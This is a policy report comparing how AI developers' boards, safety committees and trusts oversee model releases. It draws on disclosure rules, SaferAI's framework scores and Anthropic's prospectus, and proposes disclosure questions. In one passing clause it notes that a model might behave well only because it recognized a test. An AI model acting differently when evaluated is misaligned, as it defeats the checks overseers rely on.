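### The rules beside IFRS S2

The table compares these rules with the governance points in IFRS S2 and adds two points about power that the climate standard omits. The European column shows what developers report to the AI Office, and the public version may leave any of it out.

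| Point | California and New York | EU code | US securities rules | OpenAI agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible body | Only "internal governance practices" | Yes | Board's role in risk generally, and any committee for cybersecurity | Yes |
| Mandate | No | Partly, through the four responsibilities | Charters of the audit, pay and nominations committees | Yes |
| Skills | No | No | Each director's relevant experience, in any field | No |
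| Information for the body | Not in public, but California's directors get employee reports quarterly | Partly, through assurance | Cybersecurity only | Committee chair can observe the other board |
| Strategy, transactions and trade-offs | No | How the company decided to go ahead with a model | No | No |
| Targets (for AI, risk thresholds) | The thresholds, but not the board's part in them | The thresholds, but not the board's part in them | No | No |
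| Pay | No | No | Top executives' pay and how the company sets it | No |
| Responsible managers | No, though New York gets contact names | Yes | Cybersecurity only | No |
| Controls | In general terms | Yes | Mainly controls over financial reporting and disclosure | No |
| Who can stop a release (not in IFRS S2) | No | Partly, in the report on each model | No | Yes |
| Who can replace the directors (not in IFRS S2) | New York gets a list of large owners | No | Yes | Yes |

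No rule requires a developer to state how often its directors hear about dangerous capabilities, whether any director can understand the test results, or what trade-offs the directors made between safety and speed. Developers also don't have to disclose whether executives' pay depends on safety, though a listed company that links the two would normally have to describe the link.

The most serious gap is probably timing, because neither New York nor California sets a deadline for telling the board about a critical safety incident. From January, a developer must report such an incident to New York within 72 hours. California allows 15 days, and both states require a report to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A company could meet these deadlines and wait until the next quarterly meeting to tell its directors without violating either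 law. Directors who had set up no faster channel might eventually face trouble under Delaware's duty of oversight, but only after something had gone wrong.

There are good reasons to send some information only to regulators. A detailed account of a model's weaknesses could help an attacker, and companies may be more candid in a confidential filing. These reasons are much weaker for a committee's name, its powers and the date it approved a release. Keeping such facts confidential also prevents employees and investors, who may know the correct information, from noticing errors in a filing.

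### What could change

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI disclosure, and the bills before it have focused more on models than on boards. For example, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to give the Department of Energy information about their most advanced systems for a testing program, including code, training data and model weights on request. It would not require disclosures about directors like those in IFRS S2. Any bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse.

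The state laws could also face challenges. President Trump has ordered the Justice Department to identify and challenge state AI laws that may violate the First Amendment or unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* (2026). The order doesn't suspend any state law by itself. If a court applied the Ninth Circuit's reasoning about California's climate laws, the AI laws' requirements to evaluate possible catastrophes would probably be harder to defend than a requirement to name a committee.

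New York has the easiest way to ask developers for more disclosure. Its new office can consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency, so it could propose questions about boards without waiting for the legislature. A question about who approves a release would fit fairly naturally into the framework developers must publish, which already has to describe internal governance in detail. A developer might still object that the law's examples are all about incidents, sharing plans and sending frameworks to the office.

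## What AI developers' own documents say about their boards and safety committees

Developers write most of what the public can read about their boards and safety committees. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded how much twelve companies commit to in their safety frameworks. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. The median score for risk governance was 20%. A company that combined the best provisions from the twelve frameworks for each governance criterion would have scored 75%.

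That gap was wider than in any other part of the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can adopt risk committees, risk officers and internal audit from older industries, whereas methods for defining an acceptable level of catastrophic risk from AI may not exist yet. If so, most developers could improve their governance scores fairly quickly and have chosen not to.

### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

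A criterion scores 0% if the framework never mentions it and 100% if the framework meets it completely. The scores in between are 10, 25, 50, 75 and 90%, ranging from a passing reference to comprehensive detail. Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than discretionary wording such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others checked all the scores for consistency.

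The 75% figure uses the highest score any company earned on each criterion. If there were only two criteria, and one company scored 90% and 0% while another scored 0% and 90%, each company would average 45%, but the figure would be 90%. So it shows that, for each practice, at least one company has been willing to write it down, but not that any company has combined them.

The table gives the scores for seven American and British developers.

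| Developer | Risk governance overall | Board risk committee | Oversight body outside the board | Executive risk officer | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 25% | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 10% or less | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| Amazon | 21% | 10% or less | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 10% or less | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Meta | 15% | 10% or less | 0% | 0% | 0% |
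| Google DeepMind | 12% | 10% or less | 10% | 0% | 10% |

Only OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored 90% for a board risk committee. Anthropic scored 25% because its full board approved the policy and received reports but had no designated risk committee. The other nine companies scored 10% or less.

A framework can score highly and still leave the board's role unclear. Naver's framework assigns the final decision to the board "or the risk management committee", without specifying which. G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, scored 90% for a *management* risk committee, which it calls a Frontier AI Governance Board. Its members are all managers: the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. The study discloses that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework.

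Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for describing how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. However, Stelling and colleagues conclude that it is often unclear from the frameworks who makes the final decision or can veto it.

The study grades written commitments, which may differ from practice. A company that ignored a detailed framework would score better than a careful company with a short one. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing test results. SaferAI also gives credit for having a process without judging its quality, so a company could earn points for hiring auditors who know little about AI.

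The choice of documents affects the rankings too. SaferAI rates Meta above Google DeepMind overall, 21% to 20%. The Future of Life Institute's index rates Google DeepMind higher, because it also covers things like safety research and the documents companies publish with their models.

Several of the frameworks have changed since they were scored. SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced it with version 3, which removed its commitments to pause unilaterally. OpenAI published an additional framework in May 2026, and by August it was preparing a new version of its original framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The scores are therefore best read as a record of what companies promised in 2025.

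### OpenAI's two safety bodies

OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, and a Safety and Security Committee, made up of directors. Since the 2025 restructuring, the committee's members have been directors of the nonprofit foundation. According to OpenAI (2025), the committee was formed in May 2024 and oversees major model releases.

OpenAI's staff test a new model and write one report on its capabilities and another on the planned safeguards. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the advisory group reviews these reports and can recommend anything from approving the release to asking for more tests or stronger protections. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then approves or rejects the recommendation, and the directors' committee oversees the decision.

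Leadership can also decide without the advisory group, but the directors may reverse leadership's decision or order a different course. The directors depend on others to tell them what the test results mean, and the people closest to those results can only advise.

The committee's power to reverse decisions is real decision authority, and it largely explains OpenAI's 90%. But the terms that Stelling and colleagues quote state that the committee "can review decisions" and don't require it to do so before a launch. A release is much easier to reverse before customers have the model than after they have built products on it. An outsider would want to know how many days the committee usually has between hearing of a decision and the release.

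OpenAI (2026) published an additional framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on May 28 to explain how its practices meet the new legal requirements. It is the company's official framework under California's law and its public summary under the European code. It covers responsibility for risk in less than a page. OpenAI OpCo LLC, an American operating company, is responsible for complying with California's law. In Europe, the directors of a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, oversee systemic risk "for EU purposes". OpenAI does not name these directors in the framework or explain whether they are independent of its management.

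The new framework does not mention the Safety and Security Committee's power to reverse decisions, but it refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on who governs releases. California can penalize a developer for breaking its own official framework, and lawyers could disagree about whether this cross-reference makes the committee's power part of OpenAI's framework. Either way, the two attorneys general can enforce that power under their agreements with OpenAI.

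The new framework is also vague about who approves what. If the remaining risk is acceptable, a model "may be approved" for further development, internal use or release, but OpenAI doesn't specify by whom. The section on changing the framework has "approval" in its title, but nobody has a stated power to refuse a change. Seven people or groups may propose one, from the Safety Advisory Group to the general counsel. The legal department runs the process, and the directors' committee and the Irish directors see material changes "for oversight".

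### Directors who sit on both OpenAI boards

The independence of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee depends on its membership. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, seven of the foundation's eight directors, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, also sat on the board of the business. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, who chairs the committee. The committee's other three members sat on both boards.

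Sharing directors lets the committee hear about the business's plans early. Without that access, it might learn only what managers chose to put in a report. But a shared director could approve a product plan in one meeting and have to judge its safety in another. The attorneys general's rule that two foundation directors stay off the business's board only partly addresses this conflict. One of the two is the committee's chair, but the other doesn't have to sit on the committee, so OpenAI could comply fully while most of the committee still served on both boards.

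The agreements could also change. Fortune (2026) quoted a critic who would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify them if its structure made it harder to sell shares to the public at a good price. A description of the committee's powers would be more useful if it explained who can amend them.

### Anthropic's officer, board and trust

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer received the reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards and decided whether to proceed. The reports also went to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who elect some of the directors. According to Stelling and colleagues, the trust was to receive a release decision, the safeguards report and any feedback on it before Anthropic went ahead. Few developers promise to tell any outside body about a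 release in advance.

The Responsible Scaling Officer approved relevant training and release decisions and made sure the policy had enough resources. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer was one of the decision-makers or an independent check on them. In October 2024 the job passed from one co-founder, Sam McCandlish, to another, Jared Kaplan, who was also the company's chief science officer. The choice of these two suggests that the officer was a decision-maker. Under the European code, by contrast, someone who doesn't run research should check how the company manages risk.

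Employees could anonymously report violations of Anthropic's policy to the officer, and could take complaints about the officer to the directors. The board also had to approve the policy after the company consulted the trust. This rule is stronger than OpenAI's "for oversight" wording. But requiring directors to approve changes doesn't guarantee that they will resist them, and Anthropic still dropped its unilateral pause commitments in version 3.

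Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust gets its power from a special class of stock, Class T, that lets the trustees elect directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the number of directors they elect was to grow over time. The trust cannot approve or block a release. In this report's terms, it holds control rights, while managers and the board keep decision authority.

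A pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong set out how this looked shortly before Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, used the company's certificate of incorporation to work out who filled the board's seven seats in early October:

| Elected by | Seats | Directors |
|---|---|---|
| Holders of common shares | 2 | Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president |
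| Holders of preferred shares | 1 | Yasmin Razavi |
| The trust | 4 | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, with one seat vacant |

The trust was entitled to choose four of the seven directors. But one of them had resigned in May and the trust had not replaced him, so its directors held three of the six occupied seats. The chief executive breaks ties. For about five months, the trust's directors could not have outvoted the other three on a release or anything else, and a reader could not have learned this from the statement "the trust elects a majority of the board".

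The trust itself has five seats. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes it as an independent body whose trustees have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and no financial interest in the company. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. As of late October 2026, there were four, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*:

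- Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist who also advises the US government on defense and technology

These are distinguished people, but none made their name in AI safety. Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, was one of the first trustees and left in 2024. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. That may be enough for choosing capable directors, but the lack of safety expertise would be a bigger problem if the trust were the last group to read a safeguards report and had to notice what was missing.

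The fifth seat became vacant in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, as Kahn reports. Anthropic (2026) had announced in January that Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, had joined the trust. The rules keep trustees from having a financial stake in the company while they serve, but do not prevent them from taking a job there afterward. Cuéllar's move does not imply that he did anything wrong as a trustee.

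### The dispute over the trust's powers

Since Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, critics have questioned how much power it has. The trust agreement has a "failsafe" that lets a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic did not publish the size of that supermajority, and critics worried that a few big investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, could reach it. Fortune described a 2026 academic paper that preferred Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's but noted that a supermajority of investors could end the trust.

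There is a reasonable case for letting stockholders abolish Anthropic's trust as a failsafe. Nobody had run a company this way before, and trustees who elect their own successors could become careless or eccentric with no one able to remove them. The objection was mainly to keeping the required share of stockholders secret. A trust that 90% of stockholders can abolish is very different from one that 55% can abolish, and the public could not tell which kind Anthropic had.

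In the public certificate of incorporation, loops found no clause that let other stockholders override the trust. The certificate allowed the trust's stock to be converted into ordinary shares, but only with the trust's own consent and supermajorities of several other classes. Any power to dismantle the trust therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public. The certificate also referred to an unpublished voting agreement, which might have limited whom the trust could elect.

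### What Anthropic's prospectus made public

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company must file with the SEC before it first sells shares to the public. The filing describes a "novel capital and corporate governance structure" with five classes of stock, three of which exist only for voting.

| Class | Held by | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
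| A | The public, the co-founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders, the Founder LLC | 50.1% on general matters, including electing the directors the trust doesn't choose | No |
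| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |

The one Class F share almost completely separates votes from ownership. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each co-founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, and that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company. This implies roughly 17 billion shares in total, so each co-founder would own about 1.4% of Anthropic, and all seven together about 10%. They have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which would leave them with about 2% of the company and still 50.1% of the general vote.

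New York's new ownership statements might omit this arrangement entirely, because no co-founder's Class A shares come close to the 5% threshold for private developers and the Founder LLC's share carries no economic rights.

The seven founders vote the Class F share as a group. Any four can decide how it votes (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If there is no majority, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes, so the other stockholders in effect decide. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the LLC for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiration date.

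Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had reported part of this a month before the filing. Four days after the filing, Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026) reprinted a Reuters story based on a copy of it, which also reported that Dario Amodei had received nearly $18 million in 2025. But unlike a press report, which a company can ignore, a false prospectus can lead investors to sue.

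In the prospectus, Anthropic also states that the trust and its trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. If the trustees thought a release was reckless, they could advise against it. To stop it, they would have to rely on the directors they had elected or replace them with people who would vote no, which might take too long if the release were only days away.

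Anthropic also describes itself as a "controlled company", which under Nasdaq's rules is one where a single holder has most of the votes. Nasdaq lets such companies do without a majority of independent directors and without independent committees for pay and nominations. Daniela Amodei, who chairs the board, is the company's president and the chief executive's sister. Anthropic therefore technically follows the OECD's advice that the chief executive should not chair the board, but its chair is still part of management.

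### Who can overrule the trust

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. He expects the founders to run the company as long as enough of them stay, and the trust to take over after that. The employees' Class E shares fit this reading because they carry votes only on particular matters. Popular AI describes those matters as specified protections, and Business Standard earlier reported a plan for employees to break ties on some corporate issues.

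If Mowshowitz is right, investors who wanted faster profits would find it hard to get rid of the trust by themselves, which addresses one of the old criticisms. Amazon and Google hold mainly Class N shares, which normally have no votes, and public stockholders can't outvote the founders. The new criticism is that the trust is supposed to help outsiders supervise management, but Dario and Daniela Amodei, who run the company, also belong to the group that could override the trust.

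Requiring the employees' agreement gives the trust some protection. Many of them joined Anthropic because of its stated concern for safety, and a founder who wanted to remove the trust would have to persuade them openly. But employees work for the founders and often own stock that would gain value if the company grew faster. How much protection they provide depends on what majority is required and whether they vote in secret, so any account of the trust's powers should include both details.

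In early November, Anthropic added its third-quarter results and new text about AI safety to its October prospectus, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on November 17. Anthropic warns in the October version that it is incomplete and may change, so anyone relying on its voting terms would need to compare them with the latest amendment and the final certificate of incorporation.

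The filing shows that compulsory disclosure can make it clearer who controls a company. Before it, a careful reader needed a certificate of incorporation, several press reports and some guesswork to work out who controlled Anthropic. Afterward, the cover page alone gave the main facts about who elects the directors. Securities law requires companies to disclose who controls them because investors need to know what their votes are worth. There is no similar reason for it to cover who approved a particular model or what the directors read beforehand.

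### The other large developers

Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI disclose less about who decides. Google DeepMind's framework refers to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" that review changes to it but does not identify them, according to Stelling and colleagues. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold roughly half the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Outsiders can therefore find out who elects Alphabet's directors much more easily than which of its committees reviews a dangerous model.

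Meta's framework mentions a leadership team that takes part in decisions, and it commits the company to stopping development if safeguards fail. The commitment applies only where a model would "uniquely enable" one of the listed catastrophes, so a danger that another company's model already poses might not count. Even if Meta's directors formed a safety committee with a veto, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive and board chair, could use his majority of the votes to replace its members.

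Microsoft does best of the five. It delegates responsibility for risk to senior executives and includes its framework in the company's internal audit. SaferAI gave it 90% for describing how the framework fits into its wider governance. Microsoft's board has also assigned oversight of responsible AI to a committee that covers environmental, social and public policy. SaferAI read only the framework, so a committee described in Microsoft's shareholder filings would not earn credit. A score of 10% or less for board oversight could therefore reflect where a company describes its board's role as well as what the board does.

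Under Amazon's framework, testers who find that a model has crossed a critical threshold report it to the senior vice president responsible for developing the model, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. Most developers don't name the recipients of such reports. But Amazon's reporting channel ends with managers, including the one in charge of the model.

xAI commits itself to the least. Its framework allows for a temporary full shutdown of a system but only says that the company "may" order one. Between February and August 2025 it also dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards, replacing it with a statement that it may share unredacted documents with vetted testers. It does better on employees who report violations, scoring 75% for its whistleblower protections.

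Amazon and Microsoft scored below OpenAI and Anthropic on governance, despite having decades of experience with audit committees and risk officers. The frameworks alone can't show whether the two companies applied that experience to AI without writing it down or didn't apply it.

### The bodies side by side

The table lists the arrangements at the seven developers. The information on OpenAI comes from its published frameworks and agreements, the information on Anthropic's officer from version 2.2 of its policy, and the information on Anthropic's voting rights from the October prospectus.

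| Body | Powers | Appointed by | Can be overruled by | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group (managers) | Recommends safeguards, more tests or release | Drawn from OpenAI's own leaders | OpenAI's leadership | OpenAI |
| OpenAI: Safety and Security Committee (foundation directors) | Can reverse decisions, require safeguards and halt a release | The foundation's board | Possibly the foundation's full board | Stelling and colleagues, and the agreements with the attorneys general |
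| OpenAI Ireland: directors | Oversee systemic risk for EU purposes | Presumably the parent company | Presumably the parent company | OpenAI |
| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Officer (manager) | Approves training and release decisions, alongside the chief executive | The company | The board | Stelling and colleagues |
| Anthropic: board of directors | Supervises management and approves the safety policy | The trust for most seats, the founders' share for the rest | Whoever can replace the directors | Anthropic and Stelling and colleagues |
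| Anthropic: Long-Term Benefit Trust (outsiders) | Elects and removes most directors, and advises | The sitting trustees | The founders together with the employees | Anthropic, loops and Mowshowitz |
| Anthropic: Founder LLC (seven co-founders) | Casts 50.1% of general votes | Its initial members are the co-founders | Nobody on general votes, while at least four members agree | Anthropic and Wise |
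| Google DeepMind: "appropriate corporate governance bodies" | Review changes to the framework | Not identified | Not identified | Stelling and colleagues |
| Meta: leadership team (managers) | Takes part in decisions about models | Management | The chief executive, who also controls most votes | Stelling and colleagues |
| Microsoft: designated senior executives | Manage the risks of models | Management | Senior management and the board | Stelling and colleagues |
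| Amazon: senior vice president, chief security officer and lawyers | Receive reports that a model has crossed a threshold | Management | Senior management and the board | Stelling and colleagues |
| xAI: no comparable committee | The company "may" shut a system down | Not applicable | Not applicable | Stelling and colleagues |

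## How to write and score a board oversight disclosure for an AI developer

An outsider trying to work out who can stop a release at OpenAI or Anthropic has to read a prospectus, two agreements with attorneys general and several safety frameworks, and still has to guess at part of the answer. Either company could answer this in two pages. The climate governance questions are a good starting point, but the TCFD wrote them for shareholders and for a risk that develops more slowly than AI risk.

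### Where the climate model has to change

Directors can reasonably report on climate once a year, but an AI developer makes decisions one model at a time, sometimes only weeks apart, and expects the stakes to rise quickly. *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) cites OpenAI's prediction that it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. A company that reported annually would describe its oversight only once or twice in that time.

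The disclosure would work better in two parts. Standing facts, such as who appoints the directors, could go on a page that the company updates within 30 days of any change. California allows the same period for publishing a revised safety framework. Facts about a particular decision could go in the transparency report that California already requires with each new model.

The TCFD also assumed that the board controls the company. At an AI developer, control may lie with a trust, a group of founders or a business partner. In *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, Rijo (2026) reports that the exhibits to Anthropic's prospectus show that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, that Amazon caps its stake at 12%, and that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities. A disclosure that covered only Anthropic's board would omit these arrangements.

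The biggest difference is who could be harmed. Shareholders can lose what they invested, but a catastrophe could do far more harm to other people, most of whom own no shares. Shareholders also can't always act on what they read. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that holders of its public shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote, as Lichtenberg reports. An AI developer's disclosure therefore has to be useful to regulators, employees and customers, and the company shouldn't leave out information just because it wouldn't move the share price.

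The ten questions below keep what works in the climate standards and add what they lack.

| Question | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 1. Who has the final say over training, internal use and release? | IFRS S2 asks for the responsible body, but the three decisions are new |
| 2. Can that body veto or only advise, and who can overrule or abolish it? | New, though IFRS S2 asks about terms of reference |
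| 3. Who appoints and removes its members, and what are their financial interests? | New |
| 4. What safety competence do they have, and who judged it? | IFRS S2 asks how the body judges skills, but members' own competence is new |
| 5. What documents do they get, and how long before a decision? | TCFD and IFRS S2 ask how and how often, but the documents and the notice are new |
| 6. How often did they meet, and what did they delay, change or refuse? | New |
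| 7. Which managers are responsible? | TCFD and IFRS S2 |
| 8. Can they reach staff, auditors and outside evaluators directly? | New |
| 9. Does pay depend on safety? | IFRS S2, and TCFD under metrics |
| 10. What changed this year, and why? | New |

### 1. Who has the final say?

A full answer names a person or body for each of the three decisions and explains what happens when two people share a decision and disagree. It also defines each decision, including what counts as a release. Otherwise a company could give a model to fifty selected customers without the committee's approval, call it a preview, and truthfully report that the committee approved every release.

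The answer may well show that managers alone approve training runs and internal use, and that directors are involved only at release. That could be sensible, but readers should know about it, because by then the company has paid for the training and its staff may have been using the model for months.

The easiest way to avoid saying who is responsible for a decision is to use the passive voice, as OpenAI's 2026 framework does when it states that a model "may be approved". Another way is to name so many participants that nobody is responsible.

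Company lawyers will object to a precise answer because California can penalize a developer for breaking its own framework. That risk is real, but it comes mainly from promises about future conduct. A statement about the past, such as "The committee approved all four of this year's releases before launch," creates a legal problem only if it is false. A company that does make a promise can include an emergency procedure, such as letting the committee's chair act alone and requiring the full committee to confirm the decision within five days.

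### 2. Can it veto, and who can overrule it?

*How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier, 2023) treats whether a board's decisions bind the company as a separate design choice, alongside the board's responsibilities, legal structure, membership and resources. This choice mattered in 2022 at Axon, the company that makes Tasers. Its AI ethics board had distinguished members and a clear subject, but no power to bind the company. When the board advised against a plan for drones carrying Tasers, Axon announced the plan anyway, and nine members resigned.

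A full answer states whether the body can block a decision, who can reverse it and by what majority, and who can abolish the body or rewrite its terms. Even careful reporters have had trouble establishing this for Anthropic. Four days before the company filed its prospectus, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, said the Long-Term Benefit Trust could block important decisions under undisclosed terms. According to Popular AI, Anthropic says in the prospectus that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy.

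The two accounts might be compatible. The trust can replace most directors, and it has a right to advance notice of certain major actions, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance explains. loops gives the transfer of a sufficiently capable model as an example. A right to advance notice is much weaker than a right to block an action, and a company should say which one it has granted.

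A company can also describe a formal power accurately but omit the practical limits on it. OpenAI's directors had the authority to fire Sam Altman in November 2023, but they reversed the decision after nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, as Fortune recounts. No charter would have listed that limit on the board's power, so a good answer also states whether anyone has ever reversed one of the body's decisions, and how.

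### 3. Who appoints the members, and what do they own?

For each member, the company should state who chose them, how long they serve, who can remove them, and what shares, options or paid work connect them to the company or its main investors. A committee of outsiders looks less independent if the chief executive picked them all or if half of them hold stock options.

Anthropic says its trustees choose their own successors "in consultation with Anthropic". This could mean that the trustees tell the company their choice as a courtesy, or that the company has something close to a veto. One more sentence explaining the company's role would make this clear.

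The process of choosing candidates matters as well as the final vote. Anthropic has used its exemption as a controlled company to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee, according to the Reuters story in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

A company can avoid the question by calling members "independent" without defining the word, or by reporting only what members own today. A member who expects a job at the company next year has a financial interest that a list of shareholdings would not show. The disclosure should state whether members must wait before taking a job at the company, and name any who have taken one.

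### 4. What do they know about safety, and who judged it?

The company should first list the skills the committee needs, because members' careers are hard to judge without that list. At least one member probably needs to be able to read a test of dangerous capabilities and notice what the testers left out. Others might know about information security, biological weapons or how companies suppress bad news internally. The company should then say which members have which skills, identify any gaps and name whoever made the assessment.

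Anthropic's board now has a safety and risk committee. KSL reports that its members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan must know a great deal about deciding whether a product is safe enough on incomplete evidence, but that is different from knowing whether a model behaved well only because it recognized the test. OpenAI's committee gained a specialist in September 2026, when Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board. Christiano helped invent a standard method of training language models on human feedback and has spent years working on how to keep AI under human control.

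Companies can stretch "AI experience" to cover almost any executive who has bought software. They may also worry that a named expert is easier to sue, but a rule for AI could give that expert the same legal protection that audit committees' financial experts already have.

Two specialists who sometimes disagree would be better than one everyone defers to, though there are few candidates who don't already work for a developer or hold its stock.

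### 5. What do they read, and when?

"The committee reviews safety information before major releases" could describe a week with the full test results or ten minutes with four slides. A fuller answer might read:

> The committee received the 140-page capability report nine days before it approved the release, and the outside evaluator's report four days before. Staff who do not work on the product wrote the capability report. Management did not edit the evaluator's report.

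This would show whether the directors had a realistic chance to object. If they receive the papers the night before a launch the company has already announced, their vote has little effect on the decision, even if the committee has strong formal powers.

The company should give the shortest notice the committee had of any release and explain it, because an average can hide the worst case. If a committee had 14, 12, 10, 9 and 1 days' notice of five releases, the median would be 10 days, but a reader would need to know about the release with one day's notice.

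Developers will object that disclosure threatens trade secrets and security. Those are good reasons to withhold the contents of the reports, but not their dates, length or authors' jobs. If a report's title would reveal a secret capability, the company can publish a general title, such as "biological risk evaluation", and give the regulator the real one.

### 6. What did they delay, change or refuse?

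A full answer gives the number of meetings and the outcome of every matter brought to the body for decision. These details are the best evidence an outsider can get of whether the body does anything. For example, it might report that the committee considered six releases, approved three as managers proposed them, required stronger protections for two and delayed one by five weeks until outside testers had finished.

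In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. A full answer would also include which body made the decision, whether managers had recommended it and what would have to change before a release. If we don't know which body decided, the decision is good evidence that somebody at OpenAI can stop a model but weak evidence about the board's role.

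Companies could inflate the record by counting trivial edits as changes or by presenting an engineering delay as caution. Requiring them to name the condition the committee imposed makes both harder. A company should not lose points for a year without refusals if it describes what the committee considered.

The more serious objection is that directors will speak less freely. There is some evidence on this from the Federal Reserve. In 1993, members of its interest-rate committee learned that the Fed had kept transcripts of their meetings, and the Fed then began publishing them with a five-year delay. *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) found that members became less likely to voice disagreement with the chairman. *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) also found more conformity among newer members, but it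 found that they came better prepared too, and concluded that the overall effect was positive.

Both studies concern word-for-word transcripts that name the speakers. A list of outcomes reveals much less, so it should have a smaller effect on what directors say. It would still put some pressure on a small committee, since readers can guess who objected when there are only two members. Publishing the outcome without a vote count would reduce that pressure.

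### 7. Which managers are responsible?

This question comes almost unchanged from the guidance on the TCFD Knowledge Hub. An AI developer should also identify someone who checks the others' work.

Schuett argues for that separation in *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023), which adapts a model common in banks. The people who build and sell the product manage its risks day to day. A second group, such as a risk or compliance team, supports and challenges them. Internal auditors check both groups and report to the board. Few developers describe such a structure. In the review by Stelling and colleagues, the median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit.

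Titles are a poor guide to resources, so the answer should include the size of the safety team and whether it can delay a launch. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). A dated chart showing who did this work in June and who did it in August would have settled most of the argument.

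A company can also satisfy the question on paper by giving the safety title to an executive whose main job is to ship models. Listing each responsible manager's other duties would expose that.

### 8. Can they go around management?

Directors who hear only from the chief executive's staff can't easily find out what the staff left out. The company should state whether directors can question any employee without a manager in the room, order their own tests, pay for outside advice, and receive outside evaluators' reports before managers edit them.

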